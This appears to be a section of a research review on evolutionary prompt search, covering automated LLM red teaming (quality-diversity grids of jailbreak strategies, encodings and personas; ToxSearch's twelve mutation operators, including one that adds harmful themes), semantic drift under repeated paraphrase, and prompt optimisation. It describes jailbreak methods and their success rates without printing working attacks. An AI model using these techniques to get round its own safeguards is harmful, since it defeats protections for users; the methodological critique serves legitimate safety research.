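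*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) applies this idea to red teaming. The genome contains a main strategy, an optional second strategy, an encoding and a persona. The six strategies include role play, claims of authority and hypothetical framing. The six encodings are ways of writing the text, such as a simple cipher, and one leaves it unchanged. The search keeps a grid of the best prompts, one for each combination of strategy, encoding and prompt length, with length divided into six bins.

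The grid has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 cells, and the search filled 36, exactly the number of pairs of strategy and encoding. Since a program writes the prompts, each pair may always lead to the same length, in which case its other five length bins can never fill.

The study's other figures are inconsistent with each pair filling exactly one cell. If each pair did, every strategy would occupy 6 of the 36 cells, or 16.7%, but the reported shares run from 8% to 31%. A share of 31% is about 11 cells, and a strategy can pair with only six encodings, so some of those pairs must have filled more than one length bin. A share of 8% is about 3 cells, so at least half of that strategy's pairs were missing. Mitra pooled the shares over four target models, but the argument still holds because pooling multiplies both the cells and the pairs by four.

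Prompt length can vary within a pair because the second strategy and the persona also affect the text, so the match between 36 cells and 36 pairs seems to be a coincidence. It is unclear how many of the 216 cells the program could fill. Anyone with the software could find out without calling a model, by generating every combination and measuring its length.

The runs were small, with a population of 30 and at most 30 generations, or about 900 tests per target model. The judge used a list of refusal phrases to score replies, giving 0 for a refusal, 0.4 for an ambiguous reply and a higher score for compliance. In a manual check of 50 replies, it was wrong about 12% of the time. With one model, no strategy scored above 0.4, so the scores gave selection very little basis for choosing between strategies.

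All the prompts also carried the same vague placeholder instead of a specific harmful request. The scores therefore measure whether a model refused, not whether it said anything harmful. A follow-up, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026), suggests how large the difference can be. It used 400 specific requests and a language model as judge. Depending on the target model, 34% to 69% of the prompts in the final grids avoided a refusal, but only 12% to 34% led to a harmful reply.

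The follow-up replaces the prompt length axis with one for the category of the request. This axis has eight positions, which gives the grid 288 cells, but there are only seven categories, so 36 cells presumably can't be filled.

Mitra also sent the 400 requests to the models without any strategy or encoding, and 5% to 11% of them led to harmful replies. Comparing the evolved results with this baseline overstates what evolution adds, because each cell of the grid keeps only the best prompt found for it, while the baseline counts every request. A fairer baseline would pick strategies and encodings at random, test as many prompts as the evolutionary search did, and keep the best in each cell.

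### Fixed menus and open-ended rewriting

With a structured genome, every offspring follows the program's format. An encoding can make the finished prompt hard to read, but the genome stays readable, so a safety team can sort the results by strategy. However, the search can find only combinations of items on the designer's menus. Mitra describes the same tradeoff between a larger search space and results that people can interpret.

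The search space can be very small. Without personas and minor structural parts, the study's menus allow 6 × 7 × 6 = 252 genomes, where the 7 includes having no second strategy. With 900 tests, a program could try each genome three times and would not need evolution. Small decisions about the menus also affect which prompts the search can find. The software package released by Rotalabs replaces one of the study's six encodings with another, so it can find some prompts that the study could not, and misses some that the study could find.

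The teacher template shows what a menu can miss. Suppose it does badly on questions that contain a mistake, such as "Why is it summer when the Earth is closest to the Sun?" A language model that rewrites the template freely might produce this:

> You are a patient science teacher. A pupil asks: {question} If the question contains a mistake, correct it first. Then answer in two short sentences.

None of the 27 combinations of role, form and ending produces this instruction. The designer could add it to a menu, but would have to think of it first. Free rewriting can produce it without the designer's help, but it can also lose the slot or the two-sentence limit.

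Rewriting also has limits, because a search without a menu can still stay close to the ideas it started with. Yu and colleagues admit that GPTFuzzer's templates often share expressions or structures, and that it rarely finds a new kind of attack. They attribute this to the human-written seeds.

*Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (Hazman, Pham and colleagues, 2025) evolves a sequence of edits to a handwritten prompt, which it divides into sections such as persona, task and output format. A formal grammar lists the allowed edits. Some move, delete or duplicate pieces of text, while others use a language model to paraphrase or summarise them. The genome is a list of integers that the grammar translates into edits.

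Each edit specifies the kind of piece it changes and the piece's number, counting from zero. In "You are an expert. Answer this question:", an edit to word 5 changes "this". If an edit targets sentence 5, which doesn't exist, the system divides 5 by the number of sentences, 2, and uses the remainder, 1, to select "Answer this question:". Every number therefore points to some piece of text, and every genome gives a program that runs.

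The resulting prompt may still be poor English. One edit removes common words, turning a request to classify sentiment "as positive or negative" into "classify sentiment positive negative". But an edit to one section can't damage another, which matters because small generators often ruin a prompt when they rewrite all of it. On four specialised tasks with three fairly small models, the method outperformed three other prompt optimisers. It also refines the best edit sequence with a separate local search, so this result doesn't show how much the grammar contributed.

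## How far does the meaning drift, and when is drift a fault?

An offspring can be fluent, correctly formatted and high-scoring yet still mean something different from its seed. Whether this semantic drift is a fault depends on the purpose of the search.

An adversarial example must have the same correct answer as the original text. If the search turns a negative review into a positive one, a classifier that changes its label to match has made no error.

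Drift causes a similar problem when a tester is checking how a model handles one particular request. Suppose a cooking assistant has instructions not to advise on doses of medicine, and the seed is "How many aspirin tablets can I take in a day?" After several rewrites, the question becomes "What is aspirin made from?" and the assistant answers it. A judge that checks only whether the assistant answered will report a broken rule, even though the rule doesn't cover this question. A template prevents part of the problem by keeping the request fixed, but the text around the slot can still change the task.

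In open-ended search, drift is how the population reaches new regions of the search space. A search for science questions that a model gets wrong might start with the colour of the sky and end with the tides, and a wrong answer about tides still counts as a failure. But more drift is not always better. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the weaker models drifted widely, and novelty helped only while the search stayed near good solutions.

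### Measuring a change of meaning

The cheapest measure compares embeddings. Shelar and Desell turn the cosine similarity of two prompts into a dissimilarity:

d = (1 − cos) / 2.

The distance between two embeddings is 0 when they point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 1 when they point in opposite directions. Shelar and Desell use a limit of 0.10 for grouping prompts, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.8.

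Texts on the same subject with mostly the same words tend to have similar embeddings, even if one negates the other. Published attacks contain clear cases. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, print random examples from TextFooler, a word-swap attack that accepts an altered text only if its sentence embedding is close enough to the original's. These changes all passed:

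| Original wording | Accepted wording | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|
| hardly memorable | just memorable | unfavourable to favourable |
| why either is impossible | why either is conceivable | favourable to unfavourable |
| beautifully articulated portrayals | terribly jointed portrayals | favourable to unfavourable |

In the first row, the attack changed only the word "hardly" in the review. Replacing it removed the criticism, so the new label is at least defensible.

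Entailment models are better suited to catching negation. Such a model reads two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Two statements mean the same if each implies the other, so Shelar and Desell also use

d = 1 − ½ [P(p implies q) + P(q implies p)].

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.96 that "The writer loved the film" implies "The writer liked the film", and 0.10 for the reverse. The dissimilarity is one minus the average of the two, 1 − 0.53 = 0.47, which reflects the loss of strength from "loved" to "liked". A negated copy and an unrelated sentence should both score close to 1, so the score alone can't distinguish a reversal of meaning from a change of subject. Entailment models can also rely on superficial cues in the wording. Many prompts are questions or commands, which are neither true nor false, so it is unclear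 what it means for one to imply another.

A language model can judge meaning directly, but it may miss a small change in a heavily reworded text. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) planted one change in each of 80 passages, such as "often" to "always" or "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models judged whether the altered passage kept the original meaning under three conditions. In the first, the rest of the passage stayed the same. In the second, a language model reworded everything except the altered sentence. In the third, the judges saw the same reworded passages with instructions to check a short list of features, including certainty, frequency and negation. The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved the change.

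| Judge | Rest unchanged | Rest reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

In one case DeepSeek described the change as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" and still approved the passage. When a language model mutates text by paraphrasing, it rewords nearly everything, so a judge that does well on word swaps may do badly on paraphrases.

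The checklist uses few resources, but it may reject good rewrites. With it, GLM accepted only 90% of control passages that differed from the original by no more than a heading. Kaliutau did not test the checklist on full paraphrases that preserved the meaning. The rewording also introduced other possible shifts in 20 of the 24 passages Kaliutau reviewed, so there was often more than one reason to reject a passage.

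Human ratings of drift depend on the question raters are asked. Alzantot and colleagues asked volunteers how similar the altered reviews were to the originals. Morris and colleagues warn that people may call two texts similar because they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ, so they recommend asking whether the changes preserve the meaning. Even with this question, on average only about five of ten raters chose the most common answer on a five-point scale, so one rater per text is not enough.

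### What stricter checks did to word-swap attacks

Morris and colleagues used their question to re-examine TextFooler and the genetic attack of 2018. They collected ten ratings for each of 100 successful examples per combination of attack and dataset. A rating of 5 meant strong agreement that the meaning was preserved, and they required an average of at least 4. The genetic attack averaged 2.70 and TextFooler 3.28. These averages don't show how many examples failed, but they do show that the attacks' own filters accepted many changes that people did not.

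*Elephant in the Room* (2020) reports the same problem. Most of the attacks it compared fooled the classifiers, but the language was often unnatural and the original label no longer properly applied.

Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler, using human ratings to set its limits. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required at least 0.98 between the whole original and altered texts, and added a grammar checker. All the classifiers they attacked were versions of BERT.

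| Dataset | Meaning rating, before and after | Attack success, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41, 4.06 | 85.0%, 13.9% |
| Business reviews | 3.05, 3.94 | 93.2%, 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37, 4.18 | 86.6%, 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | not rated | 94.5%, 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | not rated | 95.1%, 14.8% |

The limit on word similarity had the largest effect. Without it, the success rate returned to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar checker added less than two points. A more thorough search did not make up for the stricter limits. On short film reviews, a genetic algorithm under the same limits succeeded 12.0% of the time, compared with 10.6% for greedy search, but it needed about 4,400 classifier calls per attack, while greedy search needed 27.

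Much of the original success therefore depended on being allowed to change the meaning. But the drop probably overstates how many of the earlier examples were faulty, because strict limits also reject some good synonyms.

Training on faulty examples can do harm, since each keeps the label of the original text. When Morris and colleagues added 7,382 TextFooler examples to a classifier's training data, its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell. Adding 825 examples from the stricter attack raised it slightly. The two sets differed greatly in size, so wrong labels may not be the only reason for the different results.

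### How small losses add up

Suppose each rewrite has a 95% chance of keeping the meaning, independently of the others, and no later rewrite restores lost meaning. The chance that the meaning is intact after n unchecked rewrites is then 0.95^n. That is 77% after five rewrites, 60% after ten and 36% after twenty. For a 90% chance after twenty, each rewrite would need about a 99.5% chance of keeping the meaning.

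A check helps, but some errors still accumulate. Suppose five of every 100 rewrites are faulty, and the check catches four of those five and accepts all the good ones. It then accepts 95 good rewrites and one faulty one. The chance that twenty accepted rewrites in a row are all good is (95/96)^20, or about 81%.

Selection can make faulty rewrites more common among the survivors of an adversarial search than among all the texts the operator produced, because rewrites that reverse a review's meaning tend to score highly.

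### What happens over many rewrites

Experiments without selection show what the operator does by itself. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds, using each output as the next input. The paraphrases soon began to alternate between two groups of similar phrasings. In one lineage, the US Senate's filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in one round, "acts as a protection" in the next, and then "serves as a safeguard" again.

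Wang and colleagues measured how closely repeated paraphrases follow a two-round cycle by comparing each paraphrase with the one from two rounds earlier. Their score is 1 minus the average edit distance between the two, scaled so that a perfect cycle scores 1. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5 7B 0.86.

The cycle was hard to break. It continued when the researchers switched between four instructions or four models, and at higher temperatures it stopped only once the output became nonsense. On paragraphs, a long instruction asking for varied vocabulary and sentence structure lowered the score only from 0.80 to 0.67. Editing 5% of the text after each round lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73 when the researchers replaced words with synonyms, and to 0.62 when they swapped words.

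Part of the effect comes from the method, because the researchers generated ten paraphrases in each round and kept the most probable. Choosing one of the ten at random instead weakened the cycle with little loss of meaning.

*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) found the same dependence on random choice over 50 rounds. When the models always chose the most likely next token, most sentences quickly entered a loop. Sampling delayed the repetition. One model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Another alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue", and never returned to the "we" of the seed. Individual sentences repeated exactly even though whole paragraphs rarely did.

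A long lineage of paraphrases can therefore contain very few different texts. If every offspring after the third repeats the second or third, testing twenty offspring covers just three texts. Starting more lineages from different seeds, or using an operator that changes the structure, is then likely to add more variety than continuing the same lineage. A real search also has selection and usually several operators, so it may escape such loops more easily than the lineages in these experiments did.

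Convergence does not guarantee that the meaning survives. Wang and colleagues found that embedding similarity to the seed dropped at the first paraphrase and then mostly held steady. Yet in one paragraph they print, Australia goes from "the best country in the world" in the seed to "truly one of the most remarkable places on Earth" in the seventh paraphrase. The first paraphrase had already changed goods that "are made right here" into products that "are available right here". Later rounds couldn't correct this mistake because the model no longer had the seed.

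Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, measured factual accuracy directly. They had two small models translate 150 documents from each of three collections (book summaries, film scripts and news) into another language and back 100 times. After each round trip, a judge model split the English text into individual claims and checked them against the original. This method penalises altered and invented facts but not omissions.

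One example, translated repeatedly through Thai, starts with a lorry driver who is fined after slabs fall off the lorry and wreck a £50,000 car. By the tenth round, a bus has been fined $50,000. By the hundredth, a small car has received $50,000 in compensation after hitting a rock. Each sentence is readable, so a fluency check would not catch the problem.

The choice of language made a large difference. On news articles, factual accuracy fell on average four to five times as steeply through Thai as through French. When each round went through both languages, with the two models taking turns at random, only 6.3% of the claims still matched the original after ten rounds. Adding Chinese and German lowered the figure to 5.4%. Shelar and Desell chose Hindi for back-translation in ToxSearch partly because it varied the wording more than other languages they considered, but greater variation in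 wording may also bring more factual changes.

Mohamed and colleagues also found that repeatedly rephrasing 30 news articles reduced their accuracy, and the loss had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds. In a separate translation test through French, a temperature close to zero limited the loss to a small drop in the first two rounds, while at 1.0 the decline continued throughout. A higher temperature therefore gives a lineage more variety, but also more chances to lose facts. Stricter instructions to preserve every detail reduced the loss.

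Embeddings and fact checks can give different results because a text's gist lasts longer than its details. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased medical notes five times. Predictions of whether a patient would return to hospital stayed about as accurate, but detailed diagnosis coding became less accurate with each round.

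Rewriting can also change the tone in a consistent direction. Gurkan and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which toxicity, positivity and difficulty each settled towards a typical level over repeated rewrites. So in red teaming, the operator may pull a prompt towards the generator's usual tone while selection pulls it towards whatever the judge rewards.

### Checking against the parent or the seed

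A search can compare each offspring with its parent or with the seed. Suppose it requires a cosine of at least 0.95 with the parent. This allows a step of about 18.2 degrees, since cos 18.2° ≈ 0.95. If every step goes as far as allowed in the same direction, the angles add up:

| Steps | Angle from the seed | Cosine with the seed | Cosine if each step takes a new direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18° | 0.95 | 0.95 |
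| 2 | 36° | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 55° | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 73° | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 91° | −0.02 | 0.77 |

After five steps, the text's embedding is at right angles to the seed's, even though every offspring passed the check. The last column shows a milder case, in which each change is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so the text's cosine similarity to its seed is the product of the cosines for each step.

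Real lineages probably fall between these cases or even turn back, as the paraphrase cycles do. But there are two reasons to expect some steps to move in the same direction. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), a model's revisions moved human essays in a common direction even when the instructions asked for minimal edits, though each essay was revised only once. Selection also rewards the same kind of change in every generation.

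Checking each offspring against the seed with the same limit keeps every text within about 18 degrees of the seed, however long the lineage becomes. It also gives the search more chances to catch an error. Suppose one rewrite drops "not" from an instruction and the check misses it. Later parent checks will not find the error, because both parent and offspring now lack the word. A seed check compares the faulty text with the correct one in every generation, although a judge that is consistently bad at detecting this kind of error may miss it every time. Shelar and Desell met a related problem when they grouped prompts by entailment. Grouping through chains of similar neighbours put 80.6% of grouped prompts with unrelated topics, compared with 6.6% when each prompt had to resemble a group's representative.

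A seed check needs no more comparisons than a parent check, but its reliability depends on the measure it uses. The attacks that Morris and colleagues examined already compared each candidate with the original text but still accepted "just memorable" as a replacement for "hardly memorable". For adversarial examples and tests of a particular request, the seed check should therefore focus on what must not change, such as the correct label or the action requested. A parent check can still catch offspring that are unrelated to their parents.

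In open-ended search, strictly rejecting candidates that drift from the seed would block the exploration the search is meant for. Recording each candidate's distance from the seed without rejecting any is more useful, because a tester can later use it to tell a reworded seed from a new question.

### When the operator supplies the harm

Drift can also raise fitness without revealing a new weakness. Suppose a tester wants to know which wordings make a cheerful assistant give gloomy replies. The seed is "Describe a family's day at the beach", and the operator adds "on which their dog goes missing". The reply is gloomier only because the new prompt asks about a sadder event.

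Shelar and Desell include an operator of this kind in ToxSearch. The operator prompts the generator to add harmful themes, such as discrimination or harassment, to the parent. The fitness function rates only the toxicity of the target model's reply, so it can't distinguish a reply that repeats the added theme from one that shows a new failure.

About 4.1% of this operator's outputs entered the top-scoring group, compared with 3.0% for paraphrase. The difference was not statistically significant, so it does not show that adding harmful themes worked better. Even a significant difference would be hard to interpret, because this operator could add harmful content while paraphrase was supposed to preserve the meaning.

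The paraphrase operator did not always preserve a prompt's meaning. In a published example, it turned a question about avoiding manipulation into one about exploiting other people. The generator also had a general instruction to make prompts more adversarial, which may explain the change. A high score for paraphrase in such a system could come from new content as well as new wording.

A control would help to separate the effect of the added subject from that of the prompt's wording or structure. In the beach example, the tester could also send the plain request "Describe a family looking for a missing dog". If the reply is as gloomy as the reply to the evolved prompt, the added subject is enough to explain the score. If the evolved prompt scores clearly higher over repeated runs, its wording or structure may have contributed. ToxSearch's stated aim is to find the worst replies to any allowed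 prompt, so new harmful content is legitimate there, but a comparison of operators still needs this control.

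## Do small edits or whole rewrites search better?

Changing one word keeps most of a good prompt intact, but the result can only be a close variant of the parent. A rewrite can change several things at once, though it may lose whatever made the parent work. Two large comparisons, a red-teaming experiment with twelve operators and a study of fifteen language models used as generators, seem to favour small edits. This evidence is limited because neither varied the size of the edit while keeping everything else the same.

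### Twelve operators in one search

In ToxSearch, first posted in November 2025, Shelar and Desell ran the search ten times from the same 100 seeds, drawn at random from 2,481 harmful questions. The generator and the target were both heavily compressed copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model.

In each generation the search picks two or three parents. It applies all ten mutation operators to each parent and both crossover operators to each pair, so two parents give 22 offspring and three give 36. All the operators except informed rewriting therefore work on the same parents. Informed rewriting, which Shelar and Desell adapted from EvoTox, shows the generator the ten most toxic prompts in the population, with their scores, and asks for a new prompt that is likely to do well.

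An offspring joins the "elite" if it scores at least 70% of the best score so far. An operator's elite-hit rate is the share of all its outputs that join the elite. Its invalid rate is the share that are refusals, ignore the instruction or are not questions. The conditional elite-hit rate is the same share as the elite-hit rate, but calculated without invalid outputs and duplicates.

| Operator | Elite-hit rate | Invalid rate | Conditional elite-hit rate |
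|---|---|---|---|
| Informed rewriting | 8.28% | 43.98% | 14.95% |
| Antonym replacement | 6.29% | 4.79% | 6.76% |
| Synonym replacement | 5.89% | 12.59% | 6.95% |
| Masked-word substitution | 5.55% | 27.95% | 8.34% |
| Negation | 4.45% | 18.38% | 5.67% |
| Back-translation | 4.35% | 20.08% | 5.52% |
| Adding harmful themes | 4.08% | 39.33% | 6.74% |
| Typing errors | 3.02% | 53.62% | 6.41% |
| Paraphrase | 3.01% | 40.23% | 5.13% |
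| Change of style | 2.47% | 40.56% | 4.13% |
| Crossover by fusion | 2.06% | 55.68% | 4.60% |
| Crossover of similar sentences | 1.99% | 0.00% | 8.69% |

Shelar and Desell conclude that word-level edits, among which they include negation and back-translation, work best on a fixed budget. They recommend using informed rewriting sparingly.

### Do word-level edits give the best return?

Small edits using antonyms, synonyms or masked words each reached the elite roughly twice as often as rewrites that paraphrased the text or changed its style.

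Informed rewriting produced elite prompts more often than antonym replacement, even with its many invalid outputs counted against it. In 1,000 generator calls, it would produce about 83 elite prompts, compared with about 63 for antonym replacement. If the search discards invalid outputs before testing, informed rewriting also needs only about 560 tests on the target model, compared with about 950. If a generator call and a test cost the same, informed rewriting yields 5.3 elite prompts per 100 calls and tests combined, and antonym replacement yields 3.2. Informed rewriting has a longer input, but its generator calls would have to cost about twice as much as antonym replacement's to cancel this lead.

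Informed rewriting probably leads in part because it always starts from the ten best prompts, while the other operators also receive parents from outside the elite. With a best score of 0.50, an offspring of the top prompt can score 0.15 lower than its parent and still join the elite, but an offspring of a parent that scores 0.20 has to score 0.15 higher. The experiment can't show how antonym replacement would do if it also started only from the ten best prompts.

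The case for word-level edits also relies on the share of outputs that entered the population below the elite, which was 84% for antonyms and 46% for informed rewriting. This share mostly measures whether the outputs were valid, because an offspring only has to score more than 3% of the best score to enter.

Shelar and Desell also describe informed rewriting as a high-variance operator, but its changes in score from parent to offspring varied about as much as those from swapping in antonyms. The standard deviation was 0.11 for informed rewriting, 0.12 for antonyms and 0.13 for paraphrase. The two crossover operators had the lowest, at 0.09 and 0.10.

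The ranking doesn't follow the size of the edit very well either. Back-translation can alter the whole sentence, and it did about as well as negation. Typing errors should be among the smallest edits, yet more than half of the outputs were invalid. Shelar and Desell compared twelve instructions to a generator but did not measure how much each one changed a prompt, so the operators' names are the only guide to edit size.

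The crossover of similar sentences has no invalid outputs because it joins the sentences with code instead of a language model, which could refuse. Its conditional rate looks good but counts only about 23% of its outputs (1.99 / 8.69). The rest must have been duplicates, presumably because the same two parents always produce the same offspring. Shelar and Desell write that this operator has the highest conditional rate, but their table shows a much higher one for informed rewriting.

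Most of the differences in elite-hit rate could be due to chance. Twelve operators make 66 pairs, so Shelar and Desell lowered the significance threshold to 0.05/66, or about 0.00076. Only the advantage of masked-word substitution over the crossover of similar sentences met it, with a p-value of 0.00075. Ten runs may be too few to detect moderate differences at that threshold, so the result doesn't show that the other operators were equal. Invalid rates, however, differed significantly in 34 pairs. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about which instructions this generator could carry out, but much weaker evidence about which edits find toxic replies.

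### Average losses and rare gains

For every operator, offspring scored lower on average than the text they were compared with. The average change was between −0.06 and −0.08 for eleven of the operators and −0.18 for informed rewriting, but the baselines differ. A mutation is compared with its parent, a crossover with the average of its two parents, and an informed rewrite with the best of the ten prompts the generator saw. A rewrite could therefore be better than most of the ten and still count as a loss.

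Some of the average loss would appear even if an operator changed nothing. Some parents joined the elite because of a single unusually toxic reply and would tend to score lower if tested again.

A search can still make progress when the average offspring is worse than its parent, because selection discards most of the losses. The antonym operator, for example, has an average change of −0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.12. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 31% of offspring would beat their parents, and 7% would do so by at least 0.12. Twenty offspring would then have a 75% chance of including at least one gain of that size. The real distribution is probably less regular, but the example shows why an operator's average change is a poor guide to its usefulness in a search, which depends on how often it produces a clear gain and how large that gain is.

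### Step size across fifteen models

In a study of fifteen models posted in April 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured both step size and how often gains occurred. They used eight tasks, two each in planning routes, improving prompts, finding equations and designing packing rules. Every model started from the same population on a given task and received the same type of instruction, which contained some parents with their scores and a request for something better. The searches produced about 72,000 candidates.

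For each model and task, Zhang and colleagues calculated the average distance between offspring and their parents. They measured the distance between prompts using embeddings, and the distance between routes by how many connections the routes share. They also calculated the local refinement rate, the share of valid offspring that beat their parents. They then predicted the best result of each search using regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while others stay the same.

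| Predictor | Without refinement rate | With refinement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Score when solving the task without evolution | 0.233 | 0.144 |
| Average step size | −0.329 | −0.024 |
| Local refinement rate | – | 0.528 |
| Share of variation explained | 20% | 37% |

The coefficients are in standard deviations, a measure of the typical spread between models. The first column compares models that solve the same task equally well without evolution. A model whose steps are one standard deviation larger tends to finish its search about a third of a standard deviation lower. The second column compares models that also improve on their parents equally often. Step size then makes almost no difference, and the small remaining effect could easily be chance.

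An invented example shows how this can happen. Model A takes small steps and improves on its parents 20% of the time. Model B takes large steps and improves 10% of the time. Model C also takes large steps but improves 20% of the time. If A and C finish with the same score and B finishes lower, large steps look harmful because the average score of B and C is lower than A's. But the difference is fully explained by refinement rate, which is how often a model improves on its parents, since A and C have the same rate and the same score despite their different step sizes.

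This pattern has at least two possible causes. Large steps may make improvements rarer by destroying what was good in the parent. Or weaker models may lose track of the parent, which makes them both drift further and improve less often. Only the first explanation is a reason to make a given model take smaller steps. The regression can't separate these explanations because step size varied with the model and wasn't set experimentally.

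Refinement rate and final score are also linked partly because both come from the same search, and a search that never improves on its parents can't finish above its seeds. The rate counts tiny and large improvements equally, so the search with the highest rate won't necessarily have the best final score. Frequency still mattered in these searches. The share of generations that set a new record for the search explained 20% of the variation in final results, compared with 10% for ability to solve the task without evolution and about 0.1% for the candidates' average novelty, measured as distance from the nearest earlier candidate.

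### Replacing some of the offspring

Zhang and colleagues went beyond correlation by mixing two models in one search. They chose pairs with similar ability to solve the task without evolution but different refinement rates, and had the weaker refiner produce a growing fraction of the offspring. As that fraction grew, results fell sharply and steadily on a route-planning task and a packing task. The effect was weaker and less consistent on the only prompt task, summarising dialogues.

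The prompt task is the most relevant of the three tasks to operators on natural language. In it, DeepSeek-V3 was the strong refiner and GPT-4o-mini the weak one. GPT-4o-mini was also the target model, so its prompts may have had an advantage because they suited that model. More generally, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that replacing a generator changes more than its refinement rate.

Changing the temperature avoids that problem because the model stays the same. They tried eight temperatures, from 0 to 1.3, with two Mistral models. On route planning, settings with higher refinement rates gave better final results, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.92. On an equation task, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.32, neither significant with only eight settings. They did not repeat the check on prompts.

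A model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it would do on the two prompt tasks. On a scale adjusted so that scores from different tasks can be averaged, searches with GPT-4o as generator finished at 70.9 and those with the much smaller Gemma 3n 4B at 80.4. Each figure averages only two runs per task, so the exact order means little.

### Confining edits to a few words

A more direct test keeps the generator the same and limits where it may edit. *Local Prompt Optimization* (Jain and Chowdhary, 2025) takes three existing prompt optimisers, which can rewrite the whole prompt, and adds a step in which the generator marks the words that need to change. Each marked passage may contain at most five words, and the marks may not cover a whole sentence. The generator then rewrites the prompt, focusing on those passages.

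GPT-4o wrote the prompts and GPT-3.5 used them. On two sets of school mathematics problems, the limited edits gave higher accuracy in all six combinations of optimiser and dataset. The gains ranged from 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points and averaged 1.5. On 27 harder reasoning tasks, the average gain was 2.3%. The search usually found its best prompt sooner with limited edits, although one of the three optimisers took longer on the mathematics problems. Each search lasted only three steps, which favours a method that improves quickly and leaves it little time to get stuck.

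The method controls where an edit begins better than how large it becomes. In one example, the generator marks parts of the five-word prompt "Let's think step by step" and returns a nineteen-word prompt, with new advice to read the problem carefully and check each calculation. Marking the words also makes the generator look for faults before it rewrites, and Jain and Chowdhary suggest that this extra reasoning helps. A fairer control would have the generator mark the faulty words and then rewrite the whole prompt.

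Limiting edits has a clearer advantage in long prompts. Jain and Chowdhary also tested an 8,000-token prompt that Microsoft used to choose between software tools, and performance rose by 6%. Such a prompt has separate instructions for each tool, and a rewrite meant to fix the instructions for one tool could damage those for the others.

### Asking for a small change

A designer who wants small steps can ask for them. *ELMER* (Siper, Khalifa and Togelius, 2026) tested whether this works on trading rules written in plain English. A language model translates each rule into a program, which runs on past market data. The distance between parent and offspring is the share of moments at which their programs give different trading signals, so a reworded rule that produces the same signals counts as unchanged.

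The generator, an 8-billion-parameter model, received a request for a low, medium or high amount of change. With prompting alone, the correlation between the requested and actual distance was only 0.018. Training the model on examples labelled with measured distances raised the correlation to 0.310. A further round of preference training, which favored offspring closer to the requested distance, raised it to 0.824. After this training, 86% of the edits at the low setting changed only a number in the rule, compared with less than 1% at the high setting.

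Larger generators may follow "low" and "high" more accurately without training. Still, the result is a reason not to infer step size from an instruction, and sorting ToxSearch's operators into small and large edits requires that inference.

The trained generator also found good rules earlier in the search than the version trained only on labelled examples, though its final rules did slightly worse on average on later market data (0.448 against 0.481 on a measure of return relative to risk). Siper and colleagues used the three settings equally often, so the experiment shows that step size can be controlled but not which size is best.

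### When a large step is worth its failures

Small edits can leave a search at a local optimum, a text that no small edit improves although much better texts exist. Suppose a film-review prompt asks "Did the writer like the film?", ends with "Answer yes or no", and scores 0.80. A prompt that asks for the overall verdict and ends with "Answer favourable, mixed or unfavourable" would score 0.90. Changing only the question or only the answer options creates a mismatch between them, and the score drops to 0.45. A search that makes one change at a time has to keep the 0.45 prompt to reach the better one, and most selection rules would discard it. A rewrite can avoid this by changing the question and the answer options together.

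The size of the gains matters as well as their frequency. Suppose small edits improve a prompt 20% of the time, by 0.01, and rewrites improve it 2% of the time, by 0.10. Both gain 0.002 per offspring on average. With 20 offspring, small edits are almost certain to produce some gain, while rewrites have only a one-in-three chance. With 200 offspring, rewrites have a 98% chance of at least one large gain, and by then small edits may no longer be able to improve the prompt.

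How often a search meets local optima depends on the task. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) measured this for three tasks by embedding the prompts from its searches and checking how quickly two prompts' scores stop resembling each other as the distance between the prompts grows. For writing financial formulas and for operating apps, the similarity in scores disappeared within a short distance. For labelling financial terms, it lasted about four times as far. On the first two tasks, a small change in a prompt's meaning can change its score a lot, so small steps are less safe than they appear.

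Zhu and colleagues argue that optimisers that make small edits in response to one example at a time are especially likely to get stuck. One such method, ACE, scored below the best of their own three strategies by 1.5 points on formulas, 0.6 on labelling and 3.6 on apps. These results fit the argument, but the methods differ in much more than the size of their edits.

The three strategies were random rewriting based on a summary of errors, a genetic algorithm, and a team of software agents that analyse the errors with code. Each won on one task, and the rate at which scores changed with distance did not predict which strategy would win. But the margins were small. Averaged over three runs, the gap between the best and worst strategies was equivalent to two test questions on formulas, about six on labelling and three on apps.

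An operator may also be more useful at one stage of a search than at another. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) counted which of five mutation operators first brought a test to each score level. One operator most often made the early progress, and another most often reached the highest scores.

### Which costs belong to the generator

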